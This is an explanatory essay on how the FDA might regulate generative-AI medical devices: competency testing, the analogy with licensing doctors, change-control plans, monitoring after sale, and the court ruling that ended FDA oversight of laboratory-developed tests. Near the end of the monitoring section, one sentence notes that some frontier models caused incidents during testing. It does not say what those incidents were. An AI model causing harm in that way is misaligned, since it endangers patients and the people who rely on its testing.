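Chemists who know what a capsule contains can predict fairly well how it will dissolve, but knowing a model's architecture and training data doesn't let anyone predict how it will answer a question about chest pain. The most useful parts of the file would therefore probably be the records of past failures and the promise to announce changes.

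Developers may also have little reason to take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices may be a small part of a large developer's business, and a list of known failures could be embarrassing if it leaked. Innolitics suggests developers could attract medical customers by making FDA review easier for them. That might persuade a developer competing for hospital customers, but others could decline.

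### Where the comparison with doctors comes from

In its announcement, the FDA called its approach "inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated". Innolitics traces this to three articles that the agency cites: one by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026) that sets out a framework for licensing AI, and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Lenz lists the parts of a medical career that serve as the model: training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

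The FDA has adapted this idea to device law, but passing the tests would give a device narrower permission than a license gives a doctor. A licensed doctor may treat almost any condition, including ones that never came up in an exam. Judgment, hospital rules and the threat of a lawsuit discourage a dermatologist from attempting heart surgery. A device would still be limited to its intended use, however well it did in the tests.

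A true license for AI would raise a legal problem, because the states license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and foresee confusion among regulators. If a device prescribes antibiotics without a doctor, a state medical board could plausibly regard that as practicing medicine, while the FDA regards it as a device function.

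Licensing also works partly because a medical board can suspend a careless doctor, who then can't earn a living. Suspending a model might hurt the company behind it, but it has no such effect on the model. A model's mistakes are also more widespread because every copy makes them, whereas a doctor's bad habit endangers only that doctor's patients.

### Whether a sample of tests is enough

The FDA's main argument for the approach is that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every situation that might arise, and clinicians aren't tested that way either. This is true, but a short exam is informative only if performance on the tested topics predicts performance on the rest.

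Suppose, with invented figures, that good doctors can handle 95 percent of topics and bad doctors only 50 percent, and that each doctor's strengths are spread evenly across topics. A good doctor is then about 600 times as likely as a bad one to pass a ten-topic exam without a mistake, and it hardly matters which topics the examiner picks.

Now suppose that abilities are scattered, so that success on one topic doesn't predict success on the next. An examiner can still learn something by drawing ten topics at random from a complete list. But by the same reasoning as the rule of three, a candidate who passes all ten could fail on up to 26 percent of the list. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would require passing about 300 random topics. For software that accepts any question, there is no complete list to draw from.

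Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), studied how doctors worked through simulated cases and found that success on one case poorly predicted success on another. Partly for this reason, medical examiners now tend to use many short cases instead of a few long ones. The exam is also only part of the evidence about a new doctor, who spends years treating patients while more experienced doctors watch.

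There is some evidence that models' abilities are correlated. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three broad abilities (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling) accounted for a large share of the differences between models. So a model that does better than another on a few reasoning tasks will probably also do better on other reasoning tasks.

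However, that evidence is about how models rank against each other. A regulator has to know where a particular model fails, and Epoch and Kelly et al. both found that the best model overall can still have strange gaps.

Bedi and colleagues give a medical example in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They took multiple-choice questions of the kind used in medical licensing exams and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the changed questions and kept the 68 that still made sense. All six models did worse on the changed questions, by about 9 to 38 percentage points, and the two designed to reason before answering lost the least. The new option may make the questions harder for people too, and newer models would probably do better. Still, a doctor who knows the right treatment should usually notice when it is missing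 from the list, and some of these models had apparently relied on recognizing a familiar answer.

The FDA's scheme would catch some of this, because its robustness element includes rewording and clinical confirmation doesn't depend on exam questions. An intended use also makes the inference much easier. If a device only helps people with chest pain, the examiner can test many ages, symptoms and ways of describing them, and has to assume relatively little about the cases in between. For a general-purpose model, the examiner would have to assume that results in chest pain, contract law and electrical wiring are a guide to thousands of other uses. The analogy with doctors is least reliable there, because a medical license doesn't certify that a doctor can draft a contract.

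### The comments, and what the FDA has done since

The comment period closed on October 19, and the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies. The comments included the provider groups' request to hold developers responsible.

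The Chamber objected to the idea of competency. It wants companies to show how well a device performs specific tasks under its intended use, without implying general or human-like competence. But the tasks it lists, such as gathering information from a patient, identifying treatments and recognizing when to call for help, are close to the FDA's elements. The two sides seem to disagree less about what to test than about what to call a passing result. The label could still matter, because a patient might trust a "competent" device with problems that nobody has tested it on.

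Some of these arguments predate the proposal. After the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency already had the tools to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

The FDA has not yet turned its proposals into policy. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency intends to use what it learns to develop future guidance. At a conference in Boston in October, officials from the FDA and the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, discussed how to build frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

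Formal guidance could take years. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, authorizing the first plans for changing AI devices after sale as early as 2020. If the same happens with generative AI, the first company to get such a device authorized may strongly influence what later companies have to prove, as Philips did for slide scanners.

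## Changes after approval and monitoring in use

FDA clearance covers the version of a device that the company described and tested. But suppliers discontinue parts, operating systems go out of date, and companies want to improve what they sell. A regulator has to decide which changes need another review, and somebody has to notice if a product starts to fail after it goes on sale. Language models make both jobs harder, because the model inside a product can change every few months and the model's supplier may decide when.

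### When a changed scanner needs a new filing

Under federal regulations, a company must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to a cleared device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The company initially decides whether a change requires a new filing. If it decides not to file, it must still review, approve and document the change, as the FDA (2025) reminded Philips in a clearance letter.

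In 2019 Philips submitted a filing, K192259, to change the supplier of its display panel to Innolux. The filing also covered newer versions of Windows and Microsoft's database software on its servers, a new image viewer, and support for Firefox and Edge. The FDA's *Special 510(k): Device Modification OIR Decision Summary* records that the intended use and basic technology had not changed, and that Philips found no new safety risks in the panel. The summary lists tests only for the display, and for the servers and viewer it states only that Philips verifies and validates every change.

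Philips has filed several more times since then. These are three of its filings, with the year of each:

| Filing | Main changes | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| K192259 (2019) | Display panel, servers, browsers and viewer | Safety tests and ten display measurements |
| K233204 (2023) | Three new scanner models, updated image software | Bench tests, a precision study, a clinical study and a pixel-by-pixel comparison |
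| K243871 (2024) | One more display | Safety tests and twelve display measurements |

Philips could reuse old evidence for any part that stayed the same. The display had not changed in the 2023 filing, so the FDA accepted the display's earlier test results. The new scanners had one camera instead of four, so Philips repeated the precision study. Agreement between sites was 90.7 percent, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 88.4 percent, above the pass mark of 85 percent.

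The 2024 filing added a Barco monitor with a 30.4-inch screen as an alternative to the 27-inch one. The FDA cleared it in 79 days without asking for clinical data. Philips's indications for use list every permitted display, so Philips had to rewrite them even to add an optional monitor.

A laboratory that replaces a broken monitor with a model that isn't on Philips's list has no comparable procedure. CLIA has stricter rules for modified tests, but they don't specify whether a different monitor counts as a modification. The FDA's 2024 rule on laboratory-developed tests would have helped a little. As Genzen and colleagues explain, the agency did not intend to review minor modifications to another company's cleared test. Its examples of significant changes included much different technology and anything that made a test less safe or accurate. Replacing a monitor sounds minor, but the laboratory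 can't know the images are as good until it checks.

A court has since struck down that rule, so laboratories can't rely on the distinction. A cautious laboratory would probably repeat at least part of its 60-case validation, but another might start using the monitor without repeating any of it.

### Plans for future changes

A company can tolerate filing with the FDA each time it changes a monitor, but it may want to retrain AI software whenever it has enough new data. The FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan with an application. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes listed in it without filing again. According to Covington, the FDA authorized the first such plans years before Congress explicitly gave it that power.

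Under the FDA's final guidance of August 2025, the company lists the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* points out that the test protocol must include pass marks fixed in advance.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, has already changed under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the developers retrained the software and tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease for whom it correctly rules it out). It also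 had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

The fixed targets prevent the slow decline that can occur along a chain of predicates. Fibresolve's overall accuracy can't fall below the original standard, however many times the developers update it. Subgroups have weaker protection because each version only has to match the previous one within some margin, so small losses could add up.

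*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7 percent) had a plan for later changes, and 15 of those 28 were for radiology. Plans may be rare partly because a company has to predict its later improvements while it is still trying to get the first version onto the market.

According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan also does not give blanket permission for software that keeps learning on its own, for new intended uses or for unrestricted replacement of the model. UpDoc's plan, for example, requires every future version to calculate insulin doses by fixed rules. A company that builds on a rented language model will probably want to replace the whole model when a better one comes out, and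 that is much harder to describe in advance than retraining Fibresolve on more scans.

### What adverse event reports and recalls catch

The FDA's main source of information about devices in use is a database of adverse event reports called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Most reports are due within 30 days, or within five if the manufacturer has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm.

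*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found 943. Two products, DarioHealth's app-based glucose meter and a bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes, accounted for 594 of them. The paper also says that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 percent of the reports, but this can't be right, because the four largest product categories in its table add up to 82 percent.

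Even so, most AI devices had few reports or none, which could mean they worked well or nobody reported their failures. Babic and colleagues caution that the two leading companies may be more diligent about reporting. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 32 percent had no date, compared with 22 percent of reports on medical devices in general. Two reports were classified as deaths, but according to those reports, the device did not cause either death.

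Better forms would help, but some AI failures don't look like events. A program may become less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed, or it may always have been less accurate for one ethnic group. Each wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, and the pattern appears only when someone compares results across many patients. A doctor who relies on the software's false reassurance may never find out that it was wrong.

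Recalls give another view. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8 percent), after a median of 458 days on the market. The researchers also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries:

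| Where the device had a report or notice | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both MAUDE and Europe | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| Europe only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Companies recalled 27 percent of the devices with a report and 3 percent of the rest, so a report is a warning sign. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no report in either source, and MAUDE contained reports on only 14. In some of the recalls without a report, the company may have found the fault in its own tests and recalled the product before it hurt anyone. The researchers also matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some matches.

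Recalls are weaker evidence about AI than the totals suggest. Companies recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1 percent of those that were software alone, so many of the faults may have been in the equipment. The figures also exclude failures that nobody has noticed.

Clinical evidence from before sale seems to matter somewhat. Companies recalled 7.8 percent of devices that had no clinical study, 2.6 percent of those that had one, and 7.2 percent of those whose records didn't say. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with unclear records had a 39 percent higher risk of recall than devices with a study, with an interval from 16 percent lower to about three and a half times as high. That is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that missing studies cause recalls. Having a study may not mean much either.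 *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same number of devices and recalls, found that 13 of the recalled devices had reported clinical studies, but details of the study design were reported for only four.

### When the supplier changes the model

Software updates are already common in simpler medical AI. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9 percent of AI devices for radiology had received at least one update. With generative AI, the company that sells the device may not control the updates. The FDA noted in 2024 that generative AI devices may depend on models "meant to change rapidly and often".

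The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 considers three sources of change: the device company can update or retrain its software, the model can keep changing in use, or the supplier can change the model. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering responses that range from a note in the company's quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. The agency also asks how companies should detect a supplier's changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities.

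Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate for advance notice of changes and for a fixed version of the model. A fixed version prevents unannounced changes, but suppliers eventually retire old models, and the device company then has to move to a newer one on the supplier's schedule. Until it does, it misses any safety improvements in newer versions.

A company can detect changes by repeating its tests. Under the approach the FDA describes, pre-sale results would serve as a baseline, and a changed device would be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities". In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to detect that a cloud supplier had changed a model without warning. Nightly tests are cheap, but someone has to decide how large a drop should raise an alarm. If an unchanged device triggered the alarm by chance on 5 percent of nights, the company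 would get about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring a larger drop would reduce false alarms, but the company would take longer to notice a small, real decline.

The same tests can also miss a change in something they don't measure. If a device company switched models, the new model could score higher than the old one but be worse at something the tests don't cover.

Dividing the system into parts saved Philips a lot of work, but it doesn't help when a company replaces the language model in a chatbot. Philips only had to test its new display panel because the scans stayed the same. A new language model can change every answer the chatbot gives, so the company would have to rerun every benchmark that applies to its product. Repeating a clinical study is harder still. The original Philips trial took 14 months, and a developer might release several models in that time, so the results could describe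 a model the product no longer uses.

A supplier's update can also reach thousands of products on the same day. The developer doesn't know what each product is for, and the companies that build on the model don't know what the update changed. The firm behind the hospital chatbot might test the new model and find that it explains potassium results badly, but a firm that makes legal software would learn nothing from that test.

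### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

Because no company can test every conversation in advance, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of generative devices if companies monitor them more closely in use. A company could rerun benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or track whether performance drifts. The agency also asks whether other software could do some of the supervising.

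Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. A study before sale tests one version on one group of people, and the company must pay for it before the product earns anything. Monitoring covers the current version and its actual users, so it can find problems that nobody thought to test for. A company can also fix or withdraw an online product within hours, much faster than surgeons can replace a faulty implant. Innolitics's clients would save money from the trade, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

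Supporters can add that premarket evidence is often thin already, citing the paper *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. But if so few devices have been tested on patient outcomes, there may be little evidence left to give up. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a health policy think tank, would keep the review before deployment and add inspections afterward when there are objective reasons to doubt a device's output.

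The main argument against the trade is that monitoring works best on frequent, visible errors. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month with people who have chest pain, and clinicians review a random 500 of them. If 2 percent of its answers are confusing, the reviewers should see about ten in the first month, and the company can fix the problem.

Now suppose that one conversation in 10,000 leads somebody having a heart attack to stay home. That happens ten times a month, but because the reviewers read only one conversation in 200, they can expect to see a case only once in 20 months. By then, about 200 people on average will have received the bad advice. A rarer error would take longer to find, but it would still affect about 200 people on average before the reviewers saw a case.

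A company could do better by having software pick out risky conversations for review, if the software can recognize them. But a reviewer may still miss a wrong answer. The conversation ends when the person decides to stay home, and it looks the same as one with a patient who had indigestion unless someone links it to hospital or death records. An adverse event report also depends on a relative or doctor knowing about the chatbot and suspecting that it contributed to the harm.

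Even perfect detection comes too late for the people already harmed. A company can correct a badly explained test result the next day, but it can't undo a death. Monitoring can limit how often a severe error is repeated, but it can't replace evidence that the error is rare enough to begin with. The rule of three makes that evidence hard to get from testing. Where neither method can rule out a severe failure, a company may have to restrict what the product can do, as UpDoc did by making its software lock when a patient reports an unfamiliar symptom.

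According to Lenz, FDA guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but the agency has been reluctant to use that option. Lenz also notes that the quality rules require verification after release when a company changes a product's design, whereas generative AI may drift without any distinct change.

There is little agreement about who should do the monitoring. When the FDA asked for advice on measuring AI devices' performance in use, it received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring, partly because some rural hospitals lack the staff. The industry group AdvaMed opposed new universal requirements and said existing quality rules were enough. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that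 models that don't change by themselves may not need monitoring after sale. That seems too optimistic, because a fixed model can still become less accurate when the mix of patients changes. Patients asked for companies to be open about when they update their models, and for measures of harms such as extra appointments and confusion, which adverse event reports rarely include.

The trade looks reasonable for a device whose mistakes are easy to notice and repair, such as one that suggests a cream for poison ivy. It looks much worse for one that tells people with chest pain whether to go to the hospital. The FDA could distinguish these devices by their intended uses and ask for more evidence before sale where the consequences of mistakes are severe. The developer of a general-purpose model would be making the trade for every use at once, including any that could cause irreversible harm before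 anyone reviewed a conversation. Some frontier models have already caused incidents during testing, before there was any customer use to monitor.

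## The dispute over who regulates laboratory tests

A regulator can require bench tests, clinical studies or monitoring only if the law gives it that power. For decades the FDA said it had that power over laboratory-developed tests, but it chose not to use it for most of them. When the agency tried to regulate them in 2024, laboratories sued, and a federal judge ruled that it had never had the power.

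### Thirty years of claims and retreats

Congress passed separate laws for devices and laboratories. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 and the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 cover devices, while a first law in 1967 and CLIA in 1988 covered laboratories. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) traces CLIA to concern about negligent laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s, particularly missed diagnoses on Pap tests. None of these laws explicitly specifies whether a test that a laboratory makes for its own use is a device.

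In 1976 hospital laboratories typically made such tests by hand and in small numbers, and the FDA did not regulate them. According to Papagiannopoulos in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the FDA suggested in a 1992 draft policy that it could regulate these tests as devices. It dropped the draft after laboratories objected, and assured them that it did "not intend to routinely exercise its authority over home-brew tests". In 1997 it again claimed authority over the tests, in a rule on the reagents used to build them, but still did not regulate the tests themselves.

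The FDA next tried to regulate tests that use algorithms. According to the Congressional Research Service, in 2006 the agency drafted guidance for tests whose results were not transparent and which a doctor could not work out independently. It never finished that guidance. In 2010 it announced that it would regulate all laboratory-developed tests instead, and in 2014 it published a draft plan to phase in requirements over nine years, based on each test's risk. The House Appropriations Committee told the FDA in 2016 to stop and work with Congress on a law. In January 2017 the agency put the plan aside to give Congress time to legislate.

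Congress considered two opposite solutions. The VALID Act would have put laboratories' tests and manufacturers' kits into one new category under the FDA, while the VITAL Act would have left laboratories' tests to CMS. Members introduced versions of the VALID Act in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and of the VITAL Act in 2020 and 2021, but neither passed. In 2022 Congress passed a law renewing the fees that companies pay the FDA, but left out provisions on the agency's authority over these tests.

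Meanwhile, the pandemic had exposed how uncertain the FDA's position was. In an emergency, a laboratory needed the FDA's authorization before using its own COVID-19 test on patients, and many laboratories didn't know this. To speed up testing, the FDA let some laboratories use their tests after notifying the agency, before it had ruled on their applications. The FDA later reported that some of the tests had "performance problems" or poor validation. In August 2020 the FDA's parent department announced that the agency could not require premarket review of any laboratory-developed test without first making a formal rule. The department reversed that policy in November 2021, so the government's position had changed twice in 15 months, although Congress had not changed the law.

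### The rule of May 2024

On May 6, 2024, the FDA issued a formal rule that added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of in vitro diagnostic products, which it treats as devices. It also announced that it would phase out its general enforcement discretion over about four years. Laboratories would have had to start reporting harmful errors in May 2025, and to register, list their tests and follow labeling rules a year later. Premarket review would have begun between November 2027 and May 2028.

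The FDA planned to keep using its enforcement discretion for several groups of tests, including tests already on the market, tests that New York State had approved, tests that a health system made for its own patients' unmet needs, and simple manual tests of the kind common in 1976. These exemptions made the rule much lighter, but they did not bind the FDA.

The FDA estimated that the rule would initially affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories, and then about 10,000 new tests a year. Its *Laboratory Developed Tests Regulatory Impact Analysis (Final Rule)* gives central estimates of $1.29 billion in annual costs and $3.51 billion in annual benefits, with the benefits coming mostly from avoiding harm from wrong results. If laboratories paid nearly all the costs, each would pay an average of about $1 million a year.

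These estimates were very uncertain. Benefits ranged from $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion a year and costs from $566 million to $3.56 billion, so the rule could have cost more than three times what it saved. Seven months earlier, the FDA's central estimate of the proposed rule's benefits had been $31.41 billion, about nine times the later central estimate. The new exemption for existing tests probably explains part of the drop. Even so, estimates that change this much are a poor guide to whether the rule was worth its cost.

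### The case for FDA oversight

The FDA argued that its policy on laboratory-developed tests no longer suited them. Many now used genetic sequencing, automated instruments and complex software, and large laboratories marketed them nationwide. Under the same policy, some companies also offered tests that did not meet the FDA's definition of a laboratory-developed test, because more than one laboratory or company had designed, made or used them.

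The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, argued in *FDA finalizes much-needed rule to regulate laboratory-developed tests* that a wrong result can lead to needless treatment or delay needed treatment. It also supported the requirement to list tests, because the FDA and the public would then know which ones were available.

Makers of test kits complained of unfair treatment. Roche needed the FDA's permission to sell its A1c test for diagnosing diabetes, but a laboratory could design and use its own A1c test for the same purpose without FDA review.

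The FDA's strongest argument concerned clinical validity, for which CLIA sets no standard. In its court brief, the FDA argued that a test without clinical validity would not give useful information "no matter how great the expertise or experience" of the people performing it. A laboratory could measure a protein perfectly, pass every inspection and sell the result as a sign of an unrelated disease.

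### What inspectors found at Theranos

Theranos, a California company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, shows what laboratory inspection can catch and what it can miss. The company said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Because it ran its tests in its own CLIA-certified laboratory, the FDA's policy allowed it to offer nearly all of them without FDA review.

A state inspector visited Theranos in late 2013 and found only minor problems. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company in *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2015, later reported that managers had kept the inspector away from the room with the company's own machines. Inspectors returned in the fall of 2015, after a former employee complained to CMS, and found serious failures, including poor quality control on a clotting test that doctors use to set doses of a blood thinner. In January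 2016 CMS told the company that its practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. That July CMS announced it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and ban Holmes for two years from running a laboratory. By then Theranos had withdrawn two years of results from its own machines.

CLIA's inspectors found that Theranos ran its laboratory badly, but only after it had been testing patients for about two years. CLIA required Theranos to have evidence that its finger-prick tests were accurate, but nobody outside the company had to review that evidence before the first patient relied on a result.

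It is less clear that the FDA would have stopped Theranos. Managers who were willing to hide machines from an inspector might also have misled an FDA reviewer. In July 2015 the FDA cleared one Theranos test, for a herpes virus, and the company used the clearance to promote its technology in general. That autumn, though, FDA inspectors objected to the tiny tube in which Theranos collected blood, because the tube was itself a device and the FDA had not cleared it for that use.

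### The case for leaving tests to laboratories

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued the FDA on May 29, 2024. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, filed its own suit in August, and the courts combined the two.

The plaintiffs argued that a laboratory test is a professional service. A doctor orders it for a particular patient, trained staff perform it, and the doctor receives a report. The laboratory doesn't sell the chemicals or the machine. CLIA already governs this work and requires the director of a laboratory that develops complex tests to be a physician or hold a doctorate in a relevant science.

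The plaintiffs also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. They said the FDA had found a vast new power in an old law, after Congress had repeatedly declined to grant it. The FDA replied that it was applying a clear law in an ordinary way, and that it had claimed the power since 1977.

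Laboratories argued on practical grounds that FDA review would slow down or end useful tests. They tested for the BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, before such tests became standard care. The FDA acknowledged that the rule might raise prices and leave laboratories with less money to create and modify tests. Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, predicted that the rule would "undermine access to essential laboratory tests", according to Citeline's *It's Official*.

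The law firm Knobbe Martens reports that ARUP Laboratories, another opponent, cited research showing that 93.9 percent of the tests doctors ordered in 2021 already had FDA authorization. This makes the problem look smaller, but it also suggests that the rule would not have affected most routine testing. The share of orders is also a poor measure of risk, because a rare test for a cancer mutation can decide which drug a patient gets, while a routine glucose test often does not change treatment.

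The evidence that laboratories measure accurately is better. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) cites more than a decade of excellent results in proficiency testing, including a comparison of laboratory-developed and FDA-approved tests for three cancer genes. These results are good evidence against the claim that laboratories do careless work, but they don't resolve the FDA's concern about clinical validity, because proficiency testing checks whether a laboratory found a mutation, not whether the mutation matters clinically.

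### How the court separated products from services

Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal district court for eastern Texas, ruled for the laboratories on March 31, 2025. The law defines a device as "an instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent" or a similar article. Jordan reasoned that everything listed is a physical object, so a device must also be a physical object, which a service is not.

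The FDA had argued that a laboratory's reagents and instruments together form a "test system", which is a device no matter who assembles it. Jordan replied that the agency had invented the term and used it to combine two different things, a set of articles packaged for sale, such as a COVID-19 test kit, and a collection of tools that laboratory staff temporarily use together to perform a service. A radiologist's reading of an X-ray is not a device, although it depends on one, and neither is a heart operation, although the surgeon uses instruments and sutures. Jordan wrote that under the FDA's interpretation, almost any medical procedure could count as manufacturing a device.

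The comparison with surgery is persuasive about the law's wording but less reassuring about safety. The FDA has already reviewed the pacemaker that a surgeon implants. When a laboratory designs its own test, the design may be the part most likely to be wrong, and the FDA's review of the separate instruments won't show whether the design works.

Jordan also relied on the order in which Congress passed its laws. He reasoned that if the FDA had gained power over laboratories' tests in 1976, CLIA would have been largely or entirely pointless in 1988. The reports accompanying the 1967 and 1988 bills discussed how laboratories were regulated but never mentioned a role for the FDA.

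This seems the weakest part of the opinion. CLIA also regulates the staff, quality control and proficiency of laboratories that use only FDA-cleared kits, so it would still have been needed if the FDA had reviewed the design of every test. The FDA made a similar argument, that the two laws complement each other. But the absence of any mention in the congressional reports still counts against the agency, since Congress would probably have discussed such a large overlap if it had known of one.

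### What the court said about an unused power

The two sides disagreed about when the FDA had first claimed this power. The agency said 1977, but Jordan found no such claim before 1992. Companies and people who break the device rules can face criminal penalties, including prison. Jordan reasoned that if laboratories' tests had been devices all along, tens of thousands of professionals had worked for decades "in open and direct violation of the law", protected only by a policy that the FDA could withdraw at any time.

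Jordan thought Congress could hardly have intended this. The FDA could fairly reply that agencies often choose not to enforce a law against everyone it covers, and that this doesn't repeal the law. But agencies usually use that discretion to overlook minor or occasional violations, whereas the FDA had mostly overlooked an entire profession for nearly fifty years.

Besides the FDA's delay, Jordan relied on the text, structure and history of the two laws, which he held ruled out the agency's claim. He therefore did not decide the major questions argument. He also did not decide whether the FDA had weighed the evidence for its rule reasonably, so the ruling does not address whether laboratories' tests are safe or whether FDA review would help patients.

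The timing may also have hurt the FDA. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024, less than eight weeks after the FDA published its rule. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves. Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA might have won under the old approach. That is possible, but Chevron deference applied only to unclear laws, and Jordan thought this one was clear.

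### The end of the rule

Jordan vacated the rule, which ended its legal effect nationwide, not just for the plaintiffs. Its first requirements would have begun about five weeks later.

In a letter published by the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, medical societies urged the Trump administration not to appeal (*Lab stakeholders urge HHS against appealing court ruling on LDT oversight*). The Center for Science in the Public Interest objected to the ruling because it took away the FDA's authority over an important group of medical products (*Letter to FDA Commissioner Dr. Martin A. Makary*). The government did not appeal. On September 19, 2025, the FDA removed the ten words from its regulation without asking for public comment, and called the change "ministerial" (FDA, 2025).

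Papagiannopoulos concludes that the FDA can't realistically try again without a new law. That is probably right in practice, though a district court's opinion does not bind judges elsewhere, and no appeals court has considered the question. After the ruling, federal rules still don't require most laboratory-developed tests to show clinical validity. RAPS's *FDA's LDT oversight faces an uncertain future* reports a similar view from Kushal Kadakia of Harvard Medical School, that the decision doesn't solve the underlying problems.

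### Whether software is a product or a service

If a device has to be a physical object, software seems not to qualify. The Congressional Research Service lists the status of software among the questions that the ruling leaves open. Papagiannopoulos expects companies to use Jordan's reasoning in future disputes over telemedicine, AI and software that supports clinical decisions.

The FDA has a good answer for medical software. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded certain kinds of software from the definition of a device, which it would have had no reason to do if software could never be one. Jordan used the same kind of reasoning about CLIA, but it works better here because the exclusion is part of the definition.

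The distinction between products and services is still hard to apply to AI. A company that sells a slide-reading program to hospitals is clearly selling a product. If the hospitals instead send their scans to the company and get back a report, the company looks more like a laboratory, although it may be running the same program. Most developers of general-purpose models also run their models on their own or rented computers and sell access, so they could argue that they provide a service. A model that a company uses only internally would be even closer to a laboratory's in-house test.

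A law could avoid this argument by stating that it covers AI models regardless of how a company supplies them. Regulators who rely on older product laws can expect to have the argument in court.

### What the FDA has done in 2026

According to Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026), the FDA still asserts authority over components of laboratory tests, kits that companies distribute, and some software, even when a laboratory uses the software as part of its own test. The FDA can also act against companies that label a product for research only and then promote it for diagnosing patients.

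In January 2026 the FDA published warning letters to four companies that sold HIV tests by mail. Customers put drops of blood on a card at home and sent it to a laboratory. *Self-Collection Kits In The Crosshairs* (Brown, 2026) explains that the FDA considers the cards devices and had not authorized them for people to use on themselves. The agency took the same approach with Theranos's blood tube. Lawyers told MedTech Dive that an earlier warning letter, to the German company DRG Instruments, could also be a model for regulating laboratories' tests indirectly, through their components.

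Such indirect control has limits. The FDA can stop a company from mailing a card, but that doesn't show whether the laboratory's test is accurate. A laboratory could run the same test on blood drawn in a clinic with authorized equipment, and the agency would have nothing to object to. Arnold & Porter reports that enforcement has been limited and expects it to stay that way, perhaps because the FDA doesn't want another lawsuit.

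### The bill to expand CLIA

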